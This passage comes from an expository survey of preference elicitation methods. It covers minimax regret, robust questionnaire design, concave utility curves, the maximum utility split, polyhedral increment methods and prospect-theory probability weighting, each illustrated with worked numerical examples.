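Larger menus also reduce stalling. With the three treatments, comparing any two cannot guarantee a reduction in regret, because the third might be much better than both. Asking the patient to choose among all three identifies the best one in a single question. Two comparisons in a row would also identify it, but the theorem covers only the next question, so the first comparison would have no value under it.

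The regret version assumes that customers always pick their favorite from the menu. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, an earlier paper by Viappiani and Boutilier, treats the Bayesian case, in which the shop has a probability distribution over utility functions. If customers make no mistakes, the menu with the highest expected utility for the customer's choice is also the most valuable question. If they do make mistakes, either at a fixed rate or more often between similar products, the paper puts an upper limit on how much the shop can lose by using the best recommendation menu as its question.

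### Planning all the questions for the final decision

All of these rules choose one question at a time. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) instead plan a whole questionnaire around the decision it will inform. Their motivating example is the agency that allocates housing to homeless people in Los Angeles, where over 66,000 people were homeless on any given night and about 23,000 units had become available in a year. The agency's leaders can say which of two allocation policies they prefer but find it hard to state how much weight fairness should have relative to efficiency.

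In the version that maximizes worst-case utility, the analyst chooses a list of questions $q$, hears the answers $s$ and recommends an option $x$:

$$\max_{q}\;\min_{s}\;\max_{x}\;\min_{u \in U(q,s)} u \cdot x.$$

The first minimum means the plan must work even if the answers are as unhelpful as possible. The options in the questions need not be ones the analyst can recommend.

With $K$ comparisons there are $2^K$ sequences of answers, each with its own recommendation. Vayanos and colleagues write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program and solve it by a method similar to constraint generation. They start with a few sequences of answers, find the best questions for those, and then add a sequence for which these questions yield less utility than calculated. Merely evaluating a given list of questions is NP-hard, even with only two options to recommend. When the analyst can adapt each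 question to earlier answers, Vayanos and colleagues solve a series of these fixed-list problems instead of the full sequential one.

One of their theorems shows that if the possible recommendations form a convex set, as they do when mixtures are allowed, no question can improve the guaranteed utility. Suppose two attributes have weights $w$ and $1-w$, and the options are A = $(1,0)$ and B = $(0,1)$. Recommending either one without asking anything guarantees a utility of only 0, but if the analyst first asks which the person prefers, the preferred option guarantees 1/2. If the analyst can also recommend a half-and-half mixture, that guarantees 1/2 without a question. Someone with $w = \tfrac12$ gets 1/2 from every mixture, so no sequence of questions can guarantee more.

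This result is more a peculiarity of worst-case utility than a reason not to ask. Asking clearly helps the person, but the benefit does not change the lowest possible utility, which is all that this criterion measures. The benefit does appear under minimax regret, because the mixture can be worse than the best option by 1/2, while after one question the analyst can recommend an option with no regret. Vayanos and colleagues treat both criteria and find that the best questions differ between them.

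They also allow for wrong answers in a different way from the methods that count or weight mistakes. If the person chooses $x$ over $y$ in question $k$, the analyst requires only

$$u \cdot (x - y) \ge -\epsilon_k, \qquad \epsilon_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_k \epsilon_k \le \Gamma.$$

A candidate stays in the set if the person's mistaken choices would have given up a total utility of at most the budget $\Gamma$. The shopper's mistake on query 2 gave up 0.1, so a budget of 0.1 would keep the true weights and still rule out any weight on battery life above 0.6. Allowing one reversed answer instead kept the entire starting triangle. The budget is less suitable for misclicks, because one accidental choice between two very different products can use it all up.

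On synthetic data, the planned questions led to better worst-case utility, regret and rank (the recommended option's place in the person's true ordering) than earlier methods. For the housing problem, the researchers used historical data to generate candidate policies that differed in fairness, efficiency and interpretability.

### Objections to minimax regret

The oldest objection to minimax regret is that the recommendation can depend on options that nobody would choose. In the five-product example, the analyst recommends product 5, with a maximum regret of 0.50. If product 3 goes out of stock, the maximum regret of product 2 falls from 0.55 to 0.48, because its regret was greatest against product 3. Product 5 stays at 0.50, so the analyst switches to product 2, even though products 2 and 5 are unchanged and the analyst has learned nothing new about the person.

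Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge this violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They respond that they use regret to measure how much a person could lose because the adviser doesn't know their utility function, not to model how the person feels or ought to choose. That loss depends on which other options are available. Asking more questions also reduces the problem. Once minimax regret is zero, the recommended option is the best one under every remaining candidate utility function, and removing other options cannot change that.

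Critics also find the rule too cautious. A Bayesian would point out that the worst candidate may be very unlikely, and that an adviser can form at least a rough prior. Boutilier and colleagues reply that good priors over utility functions are hard to construct and compute with, while bounds are easier to obtain. Maximum regret is also an upper limit on the expected loss under any distribution over the feasible set. Boutilier and colleagues report that procurement clients wanted a guarantee about how much money they might be forgoing, which a good average result does not provide.

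The actual losses in Wang and Boutilier's simulations partly support the critics. With three goods, the average loss from following the recommendation fell below 0.1 within five questions, but the guaranteed bound on the loss took up to 20 questions to fall that low. An adviser who waits for a low bound may therefore ask many questions after the recommendation is already good. Using a prior to choose the questions, and regret to decide when to stop, reduces the number of these extra questions and keeps the guarantee.

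The size of a regret also depends on how the analyst scales the candidates. Doubling a utility function doesn't change any choice, but it doubles the regret under that function. The laptop weights sum to 1, and on this scale X has a maximum regret of 0.1. If the analyst instead sets the weight of battery life to 1 for every candidate, the same preferences give X a maximum regret of 0.2. An analyst who stops asking questions once the maximum regret is below 0.15 would recommend X immediately on the first scale but ask another question on the second. The scale doesn't matter if the analyst continues until the maximum regret is zero. Otherwise, measuring utility as the amount of money a person would pay gives the threshold a concrete meaning.

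## Gambles that trace a utility curve for money

When the outcomes are amounts of money, an adviser has to find a curve that gives a utility for every amount, rather than the three utilities needed to compare three treatments. As before, \$0 has utility 0 and \$100 has utility 1. Without further assumptions, the answer to a standard gamble about \$50 bounds the curve only at \$50, not at \$49 or \$51, so no finite number of answers would cover every amount.

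### What the shape of the curve rules out

Analysts close these gaps by restricting the shape of the curve. Most assume that it is increasing, since people prefer more money to less. If the person dislikes risk, the curve is also concave, so each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. A third restriction is an upper limit $L$ on the slope. We write amounts as fractions of \$100, so \$10 is 0.1. With $L = 10$, an extra dollar can add at most 0.1 to utility, and the curve cannot reach its maximum before \$10.

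The table shows how far these restrictions narrow the set of possible curves before the first question. It gives the area between the highest and lowest utilities that the remaining curves allow at each amount.

| Restrictions | Area between the bounds |
|---|---|
| Increasing | 1 |
| Increasing, slope at most 10 | 0.90 |
| Increasing and concave | 0.50 |
| Increasing and concave, slope at most 10 | 0.45 |
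| Increasing and concave, slope at most 2 | 0.25 |

A wrong restriction on the curve's shape permanently excludes the true curve, just as a wrong answer does. Sainan Zhang and colleagues, in *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, argue that analysts often lack reliable information about the shape. Some people's curves are concave for small amounts, convex for medium ones and concave again for large ones, and the analyst usually doesn't know where the changes occur.

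### Decisions based on the lowest curve

The classic approach is to find the utility of a few amounts and draw a single curve through them. Benjamin Armbruster and Erick Delage objected in 2015 that it can be risky to rely on one curve when others nearby are also plausible. They proposed keeping every curve that fits the answers and the shape restrictions, and choosing the decision $x$ that solves

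$$\max_x \; \min_{u \in U} \; \mathbb{E}[u(W_x)],$$

where $W_x$ is the uncertain amount of money that decision $x$ yields. This is the worst-case utility rule, applied to curves. Researchers call the approach preference robust optimization.

In *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, Bo Chen, Jia Liu and Huifu Xu prove a result that makes the rule easy to apply when the curve is concave and every question compares a sure amount with a gamble between \$0 and \$100. In this case, the lowest possible utilities at each amount form a curve that is itself one of the candidates. That curve is the worst case for every decision, so the analyst only has to maximize expected utility under it.

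Before the first question, the lowest concave curve is the straight line from 0 to 1, so ranking options by expected utility is the same as ranking them by expected money. The worst-case rule therefore selects an even chance of \$100 over a sure \$40, even though the person is known to dislike risk. The rule assumes the person gets as little utility from money as possible, which is different from being cautious about risk. Minimax regret selects the sure \$40, because that choice can lose at most 0.1 in expected utility relative to the gamble, while the gamble can lose up to 0.5 relative to the sure amount. If the person then answers that they prefer a sure \$10 to a 55 percent chance of \$100, the lowest possible utility of \$40 rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and the worst-case rule also selects the sure \$40.

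The usual complaint about worst-case decisions is that they are too conservative when many candidates remain. Chen, Liu and Xu suggest instead using a *nominal* curve halfway between the lowest candidate and the candidate with the most area under it. They prove that this curve minimizes the larger of its distances to those two candidates, where distance is the area between curves. Zhang and colleagues start from the analytic center of the feasible set and let the analyst adjust how much weight to give deviations from it. The allowed deviations can differ by direction, so the analyst can guard more against overestimating part of the curve than underestimating it.

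### Three rules for choosing the gamble

Armbruster and Delage used two kinds of question to shrink the set. In the *random utility split*, the analyst draws a sure amount at random between \$0 and \$100 and finds the range of utilities that the remaining curves allow for it. The person then chooses between the sure amount and a gamble that pays \$100 with a probability equal to the midpoint of that range, so either answer halves the range.

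In the *random relative utility split*, the analyst draws the gamble's two outcomes at random and sets the sure amount halfway between them. If the draws are \$20 and \$60, the sure amount is \$40. If the utility curve is concave, the utility of \$40 lies between the average of the other two utilities and the utility of \$60. The analyst splits this range in half by giving the \$60 a probability of 75 percent.

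Random draws can waste questions. At \$95, for example, a concave curve already has a utility between 0.95 and 1. The *maximum utility split*, which Chen, Liu and Xu propose, replaces the random sure amount with the one where the range is widest:

$$r = \arg\max_{y}\Big[\max_{u\in U}u(y) - \min_{u\in U}u(y)\Big], \qquad p = \tfrac12\Big[\max_{u\in U}u(r) + \min_{u\in U}u(r)\Big].$$

The gamble pays \$100 with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise.

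The example uses concave curves with a slope of at most 10. The range of possible utilities is widest at \$10, where it runs from 0.1 to 1, so the first question offers a sure \$10 or a 55 percent chance of \$100. A randomly drawn question, included for comparison, offers a sure \$70 or an 85 percent chance of \$100. The table includes both possible answers to each question.

| Question | Answer | Area between the bounds | Widest range at any amount |
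|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| \$10, or a 55% chance of \$100 | Sure amount | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| \$10, or a 55% chance of \$100 | Gamble | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| \$70, or an 85% chance of \$100 | Sure amount | 0.375 | 0.88 |
| \$70, or an 85% chance of \$100 | Gamble | 0.25 | 0.47 |

The person in the example is very risk-averse and would take the sure amount both times, so the maximum split leaves a smaller area, 0.225 instead of 0.375. For someone who would take both gambles, the random question is better. Preferring the gamble to \$70 lowers the upper bound across most of the curve, while preferring it to \$10 lowers the bound only for small amounts. The random question also has the smaller worst-case area. The maximum split does better on the widest range, which it is designed to reduce, whether we compare the more helpful answers or the less helpful ones.

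If the person took the sure \$10, the range is still widest at \$10, and the analyst next offers the same amount against a 77.5 percent chance of \$100. If the person took the gamble, the widest range moves to about \$18, and the analyst offers that amount against a 59 percent chance of \$100.

The choice of $L$ strongly affects these questions. With concave curves, the first sure amount is always $1/L$, which is \$50 for $L = 2$ and \$1 for $L = 100$. With no slope limit, the range keeps widening as the amount approaches \$0, so the rule has no well-defined first question. Setting $L$ too low risks excluding the true curve, while setting it very high means starting with questions about tiny amounts.

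Finding the widest range is hard because the highest possible utilities at different amounts usually do not all lie on one candidate curve. After the person chooses the gamble over \$10, utility can be as high as 0.53 at about \$5 and 1 at about \$18. No single candidate reaches both, because a concave curve that reaches 0.53 at \$5 and stays below 0.55 at \$10 cannot exceed 0.59 at \$18. But Chen, Liu and Xu show that between two neighboring amounts from earlier questions, the upper bound consists of at most two straight lines. The range must therefore be widest at one of those amounts or at a bend between them. The analyst can check all these points with at most $6(N-2)$ linear programs, where $N$ counts the amounts asked about so far and the two endpoints. After ten questions about different amounts, the analyst needs at most 60 small programs.

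### How quickly the bounds close

Chen, Liu and Xu use the slope limit to prove that the maximum split shrinks the set to the true curve if every answer is correct. With $L = 10$, the utilities of two amounts \$1 apart differ by at most 0.1 under every candidate, so the ranges at those amounts also differ by at most 0.1. Among any 101 questions with sure amounts between \$0 and \$100, at least two have amounts within \$1 of each other. The earlier of those two questions halved the range at its amount, so when the analyst asks the later one, the range at its amount is at most half the earlier range plus 0.1. The analyst always asks about the amount with the widest range, so the same limit then applies to the whole curve. With more questions, some two amounts will be even closer together, which makes the added term as small as desired.

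When the analyst chooses question $m$, every remaining curve is within

$$\frac{40\,L\log_2 m}{m}$$

of the true one at every amount. For $L = 10$ this bound falls below 1 only after about 4,900 questions, and two curves between 0 and 1 can never be further apart than 1 anyway. The theorem also contains a more detailed bound that falls below 0.9, the widest range at the start, after about 230 questions and below 0.1 after about 4,400. A much simpler plan has a stronger guarantee. An analyst who asks five range-halving questions at each of the 99 whole-dollar amounts between \$0 and \$100 needs 495 questions to bring every range below 0.1, and doesn't have to assume concavity.

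Chen, Liu and Xu know of no convergence guarantee for the two random rules, but a similar argument works for the random utility split. Random amounts keep falling near every point of the scale, and each one halves the range at that amount, so the set shrinks to the true curve with probability 1. The advantage of choosing the widest range is therefore speed and a bound that doesn't depend on the random draws.

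In their simulation, the true curve was $u(y) = (1-e^{-6y})/(1-e^{-6})$ and the analyst assumed a slope of at most 10. Someone with this curve is so risk-averse that they value an even chance of \$100 at only about \$11.50. Over 50 questions, the maximum split reduced the distance between the extreme candidates fastest, measured by either area or largest vertical gap. It did so even though a person with this curve takes the gamble in the first question, which is the less helpful answer. The random utility split did better than the relative version, which the researchers attribute to the curve's concavity. They report that the maximum split also did best in preliminary tests with an automated investment adviser. The 50-question comparison used only one curve and assumed perfect answers, so it does not show how the rules compare for people who are less risk-averse or who make mistakes.

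### Gains and losses

People often avoid risks when they stand to gain and seek them when they stand to lose. An S-shaped utility curve represents this pattern by being concave for gains and convex for losses. Chen, Liu and Xu extend the maximum split to such curves by treating the two halves separately. Rotating the loss half by 180 degrees around the origin makes it increasing and concave, so the same linear programs can be used to compute its bounds. Each question compares a sure gain or loss with a gamble between the worst loss and the best gain.

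The analyst must know in advance where losses begin. This reference point may not be zero, and it can change over time. Chen, Liu and Xu leave finding it to future research.

Their scale also makes an assumption about the person's preferences. They set $u(-1) = -1$, $u(0) = 0$ and $u(1) = 1$, but an analyst can choose only two of these values freely, because utility has no natural zero or unit. If the worst outcome is losing \$100 and the best is winning \$100, the three values together make an even chance of either as good as no change. The set therefore excludes the true curve of anyone who would refuse that bet. An analyst could avoid this by fixing only the two extremes and using standard gambles to find the utility of zero.

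If the analyst knows only that the curve is increasing and has a slope of at most $L$, the bounds are simple to calculate. Between two amounts from earlier questions, each bound has a flat part and a part with slope $L$. The bounds are much further apart than for concave curves, so the analyst needs to ask more questions.

### Curves as increment vectors

The polyhedral method needs a finite number of unknowns. Zhang and colleagues obtain them by approximating the curve with straight pieces. The analyst chooses breakpoints $x_1 < x_2 < \dots < x_{N+1}$, and the unknowns are the rises in utility between them:

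$$v_i = u(x_{i+1}) - u(x_i), \qquad v_1 + \dots + v_N = 1.$$

This list of rises is the *increment vector*. If the curve is increasing, no increment is negative.

Breakpoints at \$0, \$10, \$50 and \$100 give three nonnegative utility increments that sum to 1. The feasible set is the same triangle as in the laptop example, with increments in place of the weights on speed, battery life and lightness, and amounts of money in place of laptops. The utility of \$30 is the whole first increment plus half of the second, so \$30 has the "attributes" $(1, \tfrac12, 0)$. A lottery's attributes are the averages of its outcomes' attributes, weighted by probability. If all its outcomes are breakpoints, its attributes are the chances of winning at least \$10, at least \$50 and at least \$100.

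Expected utility is linear in the increments, so each answer cuts the triangle along a straight line. Shape restrictions also become linear inequalities. Concavity, for example, means that the slopes of the pieces never increase:

$$\frac{v_1}{10} \ge \frac{v_2}{40} \ge \frac{v_3}{50}.$$

This leaves a smaller triangle with 40 percent of the original area. The method does not need a slope limit, though. Zhang and colleagues require only that the curve be increasing.

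The modified polyhedral method follows the original until it designs the question. As in the original, the two points where the longest axis meets the boundary represent two imaginary people. One chooses the best two-outcome lottery and the other the best sure amount, but neither may choose anything worth more than a budget $D$ to a person at the analytic center.

In the starting triangle, the center is $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$ and the axis can run from $(\tfrac23, 0, \tfrac13)$ to $(0, \tfrac23, \tfrac13)$, as it did for laptops. With $D = \tfrac13$, the person at the first point chooses a sure \$10. For the person at the second point, an even chance of \$50 is one of several equally good lotteries. The resulting question gives the cut $v_1 = v_2$, the same cut as query 1 in the laptop example.

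However, the analyst has less control than with laptops. Everyone prefers more money, so the second imaginary person always chooses the largest sure amount within the budget, whatever their utility function is. The analyst can therefore adapt only the lottery to the direction of the longest axis. Finding the best lottery is also hard because the analyst must choose its outcomes and probability together, a problem Wei and colleagues describe as highly nonconvex.

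### When the approximation reverses a choice

Straight pieces can introduce a new kind of error, even if the person answers correctly. Wei and colleagues illustrate it with the curve $u(x) = 1-(x-1)^2$ and the breakpoints 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, which in dollars are the breakpoints from the previous example. The true increments are 0.19, 0.56 and 0.25. The person chooses between a sure \$30 and a lottery that pays \$10 with probability 0.45 and \$50 with probability 0.55.

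| | Sure \$30 | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| True curve | 0.510 | 0.498 |
| Approximation with straight pieces | 0.470 | 0.498 |

The person correctly chooses the sure amount, but the approximation predicts that they will choose the lottery, which is a *direction error*. Under the approximation, the answer implies $-0.05\,v_2 \ge 0$. Since $v_2$ cannot be negative, it must be zero, so the only curves left are flat between \$10 and \$50. The true curve rises by 0.56 there.

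The analyst would probably notice the problem in this case, because a strict preference for the sure amount leaves no increasing curve. Other direction errors can rule out the true increments without producing a contradiction. The approximation is also biased when the curve is concave. A straight line between two points on the curve never lies above it, so sure amounts between breakpoints will look less attractive than they are.

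Zhang and colleagues add every outcome in the question to the list of breakpoints before they make the cut. With a new breakpoint at \$30, the second increment splits into a rise $a$ from \$10 to \$30 and a rise $b$ from \$30 to \$50. The answer now implies

$$0.45\,a \ge 0.55\,b.$$

The true values, 0.32 and 0.24, satisfy the inequality, so they stay in the set. The analyst then has to rewrite all earlier inequalities in terms of the new increments. Each question can add up to three breakpoints, so the number of unknowns can grow faster than the number of answers. When Chen, Liu and Xu tested this method on their concave curve, it converged much faster from initial breakpoints of \$0, \$10 and \$100 than from \$0, \$25, \$75 and \$100.

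The other solution is to ask only about amounts that are breakpoints. The approximation is exact there, so it always agrees with the person's true preference. Wei and colleagues use this approach when the true curve is not made up of straight pieces. The approximation can still be wrong between breakpoints, but they prove that for an increasing curve with slope at most $L$, the error is at most $Lh/4$, where $h$ is the widest gap between breakpoints. With $L = 10$, using 25 pieces with breakpoints \$4 apart guarantees an error of at most 0.1. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would take 250 pieces.

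### Lotteries for any cut

The provably convergent polyhedral method needs cuts at right angles to one another, so the analyst must be able to produce any cut it requires. A choice between a sure amount and a two-outcome lottery has only four adjustable numbers (three amounts and a probability), while a cut has one for each free increment.

Such a question can fail even with three pieces. For the cut $v_2 = \tfrac12$ with breakpoints at \$0, \$10, \$50 and \$100, one side of the question has to put more weight on \$0 and \$50, and the other on \$10 and \$100. A sure amount cannot be either side, because under the approximation it is equivalent to a mixture of two neighboring breakpoints.

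Wei and colleagues prove that two lotteries with more outcomes can produce any cut. Their lotteries draw on the lowest amount and one amount from each piece of the curve. If those amounts are the breakpoints themselves, the analyst can construct the lotteries for $v_2 = \tfrac12$ as follows:

1. As with laptops, the analyst finds differences in attributes that give the cut. Here they are $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$.
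2. The attributes are the chances of winning at least \$10, \$50 and \$100. Subtracting each difference from the one before it gives the differences in the probability of each exact amount, which are $+\tfrac12$ for \$0, $-1$ for \$10, $+1$ for \$50 and $-\tfrac12$ for \$100.
3. The analyst puts the amounts with positive differences in lottery A and those with negative differences in lottery B, then scales the numbers so that each lottery's probabilities sum to 1.

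Lottery A pays \$50 with probability 2/3 and otherwise nothing. Lottery B pays \$10 with probability 2/3 and \$100 with probability 1/3. A's expected utility exceeds B's by $\tfrac23 v_2 - \tfrac13$, which is positive exactly when $v_2 > \tfrac12$.

The extra outcomes make the questions harder to answer. With ten pieces, the two lotteries can contain 11 different amounts between them. Wei and colleagues keep the lotteries as different as possible, so an amount rarely appears in both. Even so, the person has to weigh many small probabilities.

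Their worked example has breakpoints at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Its lotteries use amounts midway between breakpoints, and the directions of the cuts come from a numerical calculation. But the convergence theorem allows any directions at right angles to one another, so the analyst can round the directions and use amounts at the breakpoints instead. The last column gives questions simplified in this way, which make nearly the same cuts.

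| Approximate cut | Question in the worked example (otherwise nothing) | Simpler question |
|---|---|---|
| $v_1 = v_2$ | 0.5 with probability 0.751, or a lottery with 1.5 at 0.246 and 2.5 at 0.003 | A sure 1, or an even chance of 2 |
| $v_1 + v_2 = \tfrac23$ | 1.5 at 0.157 and 2.5 at 0.343, or 0.5 at 0.163 and 3.5 at 0.337 | A sure 2, or a 2/3 chance of 4 |
| $v_3 = \tfrac13$ | 1.5 at 0.368 and 3.5 at 0.052, or 0.5 at 0.370 and 2.5 at 0.209 | A 3/4 chance of 3, or a lottery with 2 at 3/4 and 4 at 1/4 |

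The simpler questions are easier to read. Their differences in expected utility are also four to ten times as large, which should make mistakes less likely. With more pieces or an irregular feasible set, the analyst may not find such convenient numbers.

For a smooth curve, the analyst keeps the breakpoints fixed and makes rounds of orthogonal cuts until the ball around the set is small enough, then adds a breakpoint in the middle of the widest gap and repeats both steps. Each new breakpoint adds an unknown, and so an extra question to every later round.

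Wei and colleagues tested this on a curve that rises mostly between 0 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 4, without assuming that the curve was concave. Starting with breakpoints at 0, 0.6, 2 and 4, the procedure needed 80 questions to bring the worst-case area between a candidate and the true curve below 0.1. Starting with breakpoints at 0, 3, 3.5 and 4, it needed only 54. The second set did better because its widest gap covers the steep part of the curve and is therefore the first to receive new breakpoints, even though all the set's initial detail is where the curve is flat. In the first test, questions 16 to 62 reduced the worst-case area only from 0.17 to 0.15, because most of the new breakpoints fell on the flat part.

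After 100 questions in the first test, some remaining candidate was still 0.2 away from the true curve at some amount. The rule for adding breakpoints uses only the distance between them, while the maximum utility split selects the amount where the utility is most uncertain. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a bisection step to their polyhedral method, which would let an analyst target such amounts directly.

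## People who weight probabilities

The gamble methods described so far assume that people choose the option with the higher expected utility. If they don't, even a careful, honest answer can mislead the analyst. *Preference Elicitation for Risky Prospects* (Hines and Larson, 2010) describes an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which most people prefer a sure \$3,000 to an 80 percent chance of \$4,000. People also tend to prefer a 20 percent chance of \$4,000 to a 25 percent chance of \$3,000.

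No utility function fits both choices. If \$0 has utility 0, the first choice implies $u(3000) > 0.8\,u(4000)$. The second implies $0.2\,u(4000) > 0.25\,u(3000)$, which is the same as $u(3000) < 0.8\,u(4000)$. An analyst who used both choices to rule out candidates would have none left.

### Cumulative prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is *cumulative prospect theory*, which they put into its current form in 1992. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as their present wealth. A value function $u$ gives the utility of each gain or loss. It is usually S-shaped, and steeper for losses than for gains. People also replace probabilities with decision weights, using a weighting function $w^+$ for gains and another, $w^-$, for losses.

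Sainan Zhang, Erick Delage and Huifu Xu list Tversky and Kahneman's estimates in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*. A gain of $x$ has utility $x^{0.88}$, a loss of the same size has utility $-2.25\,x^{0.88}$, and the weighting functions have the form

$$w(p) = \frac{p^\gamma}{\big(p^\gamma + (1-p)^\gamma\big)^{1/\gamma}},$$

where $\gamma$ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

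| Probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 25% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 75% | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 95% | 0.79 | 0.85 |

Someone with these weights gives small chances more weight than expected utility does, and large chances less. This explains the two choices above. The utility of \$3,000 is 0.78 times that of \$4,000, but an 80 percent chance has a weight of only 0.61, so the person takes the sure amount. In the second choice, the weights of the two chances are close (0.26 and 0.29), so the person chooses the gamble with the larger prize.

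When a lottery has several gains, the weight of each gain depends on its rank. Suppose the lottery pays \$100 with probability 0.1, \$50 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The weight of \$100 is $w^+(0.1) = 0.19$, and the weight of \$50 is $w^+(0.5) - w^+(0.1) = 0.23$. The \$50 prize is four times as likely but has only slightly more weight. Losses are weighted the same way, starting from the largest loss.

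If a lottery can end in a gain or a loss, the weights need not sum to 1. With the estimates above, they sum to 0.87 when the two outcomes are equally likely, and a person who could lose \$100 on a coin toss would accept the bet only if they could win at least about \$274.

### What a standard gamble measures

In a standard gamble, the analyst offers a choice between a sure \$50 and a chance $\lambda$ of \$100. If \$100 has utility 1, the gamble is worth $w^+(\lambda)$ to the person, but an analyst who assumes expected utility will value it at $\lambda$.

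Suppose the analyst knows that the curve is concave, so $u(50)$ lies between 0.5 and 1. The true value is $0.5^{0.88} = 0.54$. The analyst first offers a 75 percent chance of \$100. The person weights this probability at 0.57, which is above 0.54, and takes the gamble. The analyst correctly concludes that $u(50) \le 0.75$. The analyst next offers a 62.5 percent chance. The person weights it at 0.49, which is below 0.54, and takes the sure \$50. The analyst concludes that $u(50) \ge 0.625$, which excludes the true curve.

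Further questions about \$50 would all agree with one another and lead the analyst to 0.71. With random response errors, repeating a question helps, but here the person would give the same answer every time. The direction of the bias also changes along the curve:

| Sure amount | True utility | Utility inferred from standard gambles |
|---|---|---|
| \$10 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| \$25 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| \$50 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
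| \$90 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The true curve is concave and nearly straight, but the inferred curve is too low for small amounts and too high for large ones. At \$10, the inferred curve falls below the straight line from \$0 to \$100, which no concave curve can do. An analyst might find this contradiction by asking about small amounts, but not by asking only about \$50.

Hines and Larson tested how much this bias could affect a recommendation. They simulated a person with Tversky and Kahneman's value and weighting functions for gains. The person had two options: a 95 percent chance of a middle prize, which varied between runs, or an 85 percent chance of \$3,500. The adviser asked standard gamble questions, chosen by Wang and Boutilier's expected improvement rule, until minimax regret was at most 0.01. In 31.5 percent of runs, the actual loss exceeded the supposed guarantee. The excess was above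 0.1 in 12.5 percent of runs and above 0.15 in 4 percent.

### Questions that cancel the weights

Hines and Larson designed questions whose answers reveal utility without requiring the whole weighting function. Hines (2011) calls this the *gamble equivalence method* in *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*. It deals only with gains, although Hines and Larson say it extends easily to losses.

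The method begins with *configuration queries*, which look for a probability $p^*$ that has half the weight of its complement:

$$\frac{w(p^*)}{w(1-p^*)} = \frac12.$$

Without probability weighting, $p^*$ would be 1/3. For the person in the example it is about 0.243. To find it, the analyst first needs an amount $z$ with twice the utility of \$100:

1. The analyst picks two larger amounts, such as \$300 and \$600, and asks for the probability $p$ that makes two lotteries equally good. One pays \$600 with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. The other pays \$300 with probability $p$ and otherwise \$100. The example person would answer about 29 percent.
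2. The analyst keeps this $p$ and raises the consolation prizes from nothing and \$100 to \$100 and $z$. The person names the $z$ that makes the lotteries equally good again, here about \$220.
3. The person compares a chance $p$ of \$220 with a chance $1-p$ of \$100. Choosing the \$220 lottery means that $2w(p) > w(1-p)$, so $p$ is above $p^*$. The analyst repeats this comparison with different values of $p$, halving the range each time.

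The second step works because the increase from \$300 to \$600 has the same weight in both questions. In the first question it balances the gain in utility from \$0 to \$100, and in the second it balances the gain from \$100 to $z$, so these two gains must be equal. The idea comes from Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe's method for building a chain of amounts equally spaced in utility. Their method cannot be used to ask about amounts between those in the chain.

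*Outcome queries* can fill those gaps. The analyst takes two amounts $s < t$ whose utilities are already clear and asks for the amount $y$ that makes these lotteries equally good:

- $t$ with probability $p^*$, otherwise $s$
- $y$ with probability $1-p^*$, otherwise $s$

Since the second chance has twice the weight of the first, $y$ must be half as far above $s$ in utility:

$$u(y) = \frac{u(s) + u(t)}{2}.$$

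With $s = \$0$ and $t = \$100$, the example person would answer about \$45, so \$45 has utility 0.5. Larger amounts then have utility of at least 0.5, and smaller amounts at most 0.5. The next query might use \$45 and \$100 to find the amount with utility 0.75.

The analyst chooses the pair $(s,t)$ by its likely effect on minimax regret. The main heuristic fits a curve $x^\alpha$ to the known points, predicts the answer to each possible query and selects the query with the lowest predicted regret. If no predicted answer would reduce regret, a second heuristic treats every answer between $s$ and $t$ as equally likely and estimates the average improvement. In the main test, the analyst needed the second heuristic for only 4 of 351 queries.

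The tests used 8 possible amounts, 27 decisions and 60 simulated people for each method. For people who weighted probabilities, the heuristics reduced minimax regret faster than random outcome queries did. For people who maximized expected utility, outcome queries also did better than standard gambles, both with random questions and with each method's own heuristics.

This comparison is biased toward outcome queries. The counts leave out the configuration queries, which averaged 14 per person and cannot reduce regret themselves. In the main test, people answered only about six outcome queries each. Answering an outcome query also requires giving an exact amount, while a standard gamble requires only a choice. If someone can't say precisely when two lotteries are equally good, the error carries into later queries, which use the earlier answers as $s$ or $t$.

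Hines and Larson recognize that people may not be able to compare the configuration lotteries accurately enough and suggest working with upper and lower bounds on $p^*$. Hines left experiments with people to future work.

### When two unknown functions multiply each other

Polyhedral methods face another difficulty. Suppose a person prefers a sure \$40 to an even chance of \$80. The answer implies

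$$u(40) \ge w^+(0.5)\,u(80).$$

If the analyst doesn't know either function, the right-hand side is a product of two unknowns, so the answer no longer cuts the set along a flat surface, and the remaining set may not be convex. For example, if $u(40) = 0.3$, the values $w^+(0.5) = 0.9$ and $u(80) = 0.33$ fit the answer, and so do 0.3 and 0.99, but their averages, 0.6 and 0.66, don't.

Zhang, Delage and Xu avoid such products by using four types of question. Types 1 and 2 fix the utility of the lottery's only prize or loss, and types 3 and 4 use estimates of the weights:

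| Type | Lottery | Sure alternative | What the analyst learns about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The worst loss or nothing | A smaller loss | $w^-$ and the loss half of $u$ |
| 2 | The best gain or nothing | A smaller gain | $w^+$ and the gain half of $u$ |
| 3 | The best gain or the worst loss | Nothing | The relative scale of the two halves |
| 4 | A gain or a loss | An amount in between | The whole of $u$ |

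Type 2 is the ordinary standard gamble with a different interpretation. When the example person prefers a sure \$50 to a 62.5 percent chance of \$100, the analyst concludes only that $u(50) \ge w^+(0.625)$. This inequality is linear in the unknowns, and it is true for this person, whose $u(50)$ is 0.54 and $w^+(0.625)$ is 0.49.

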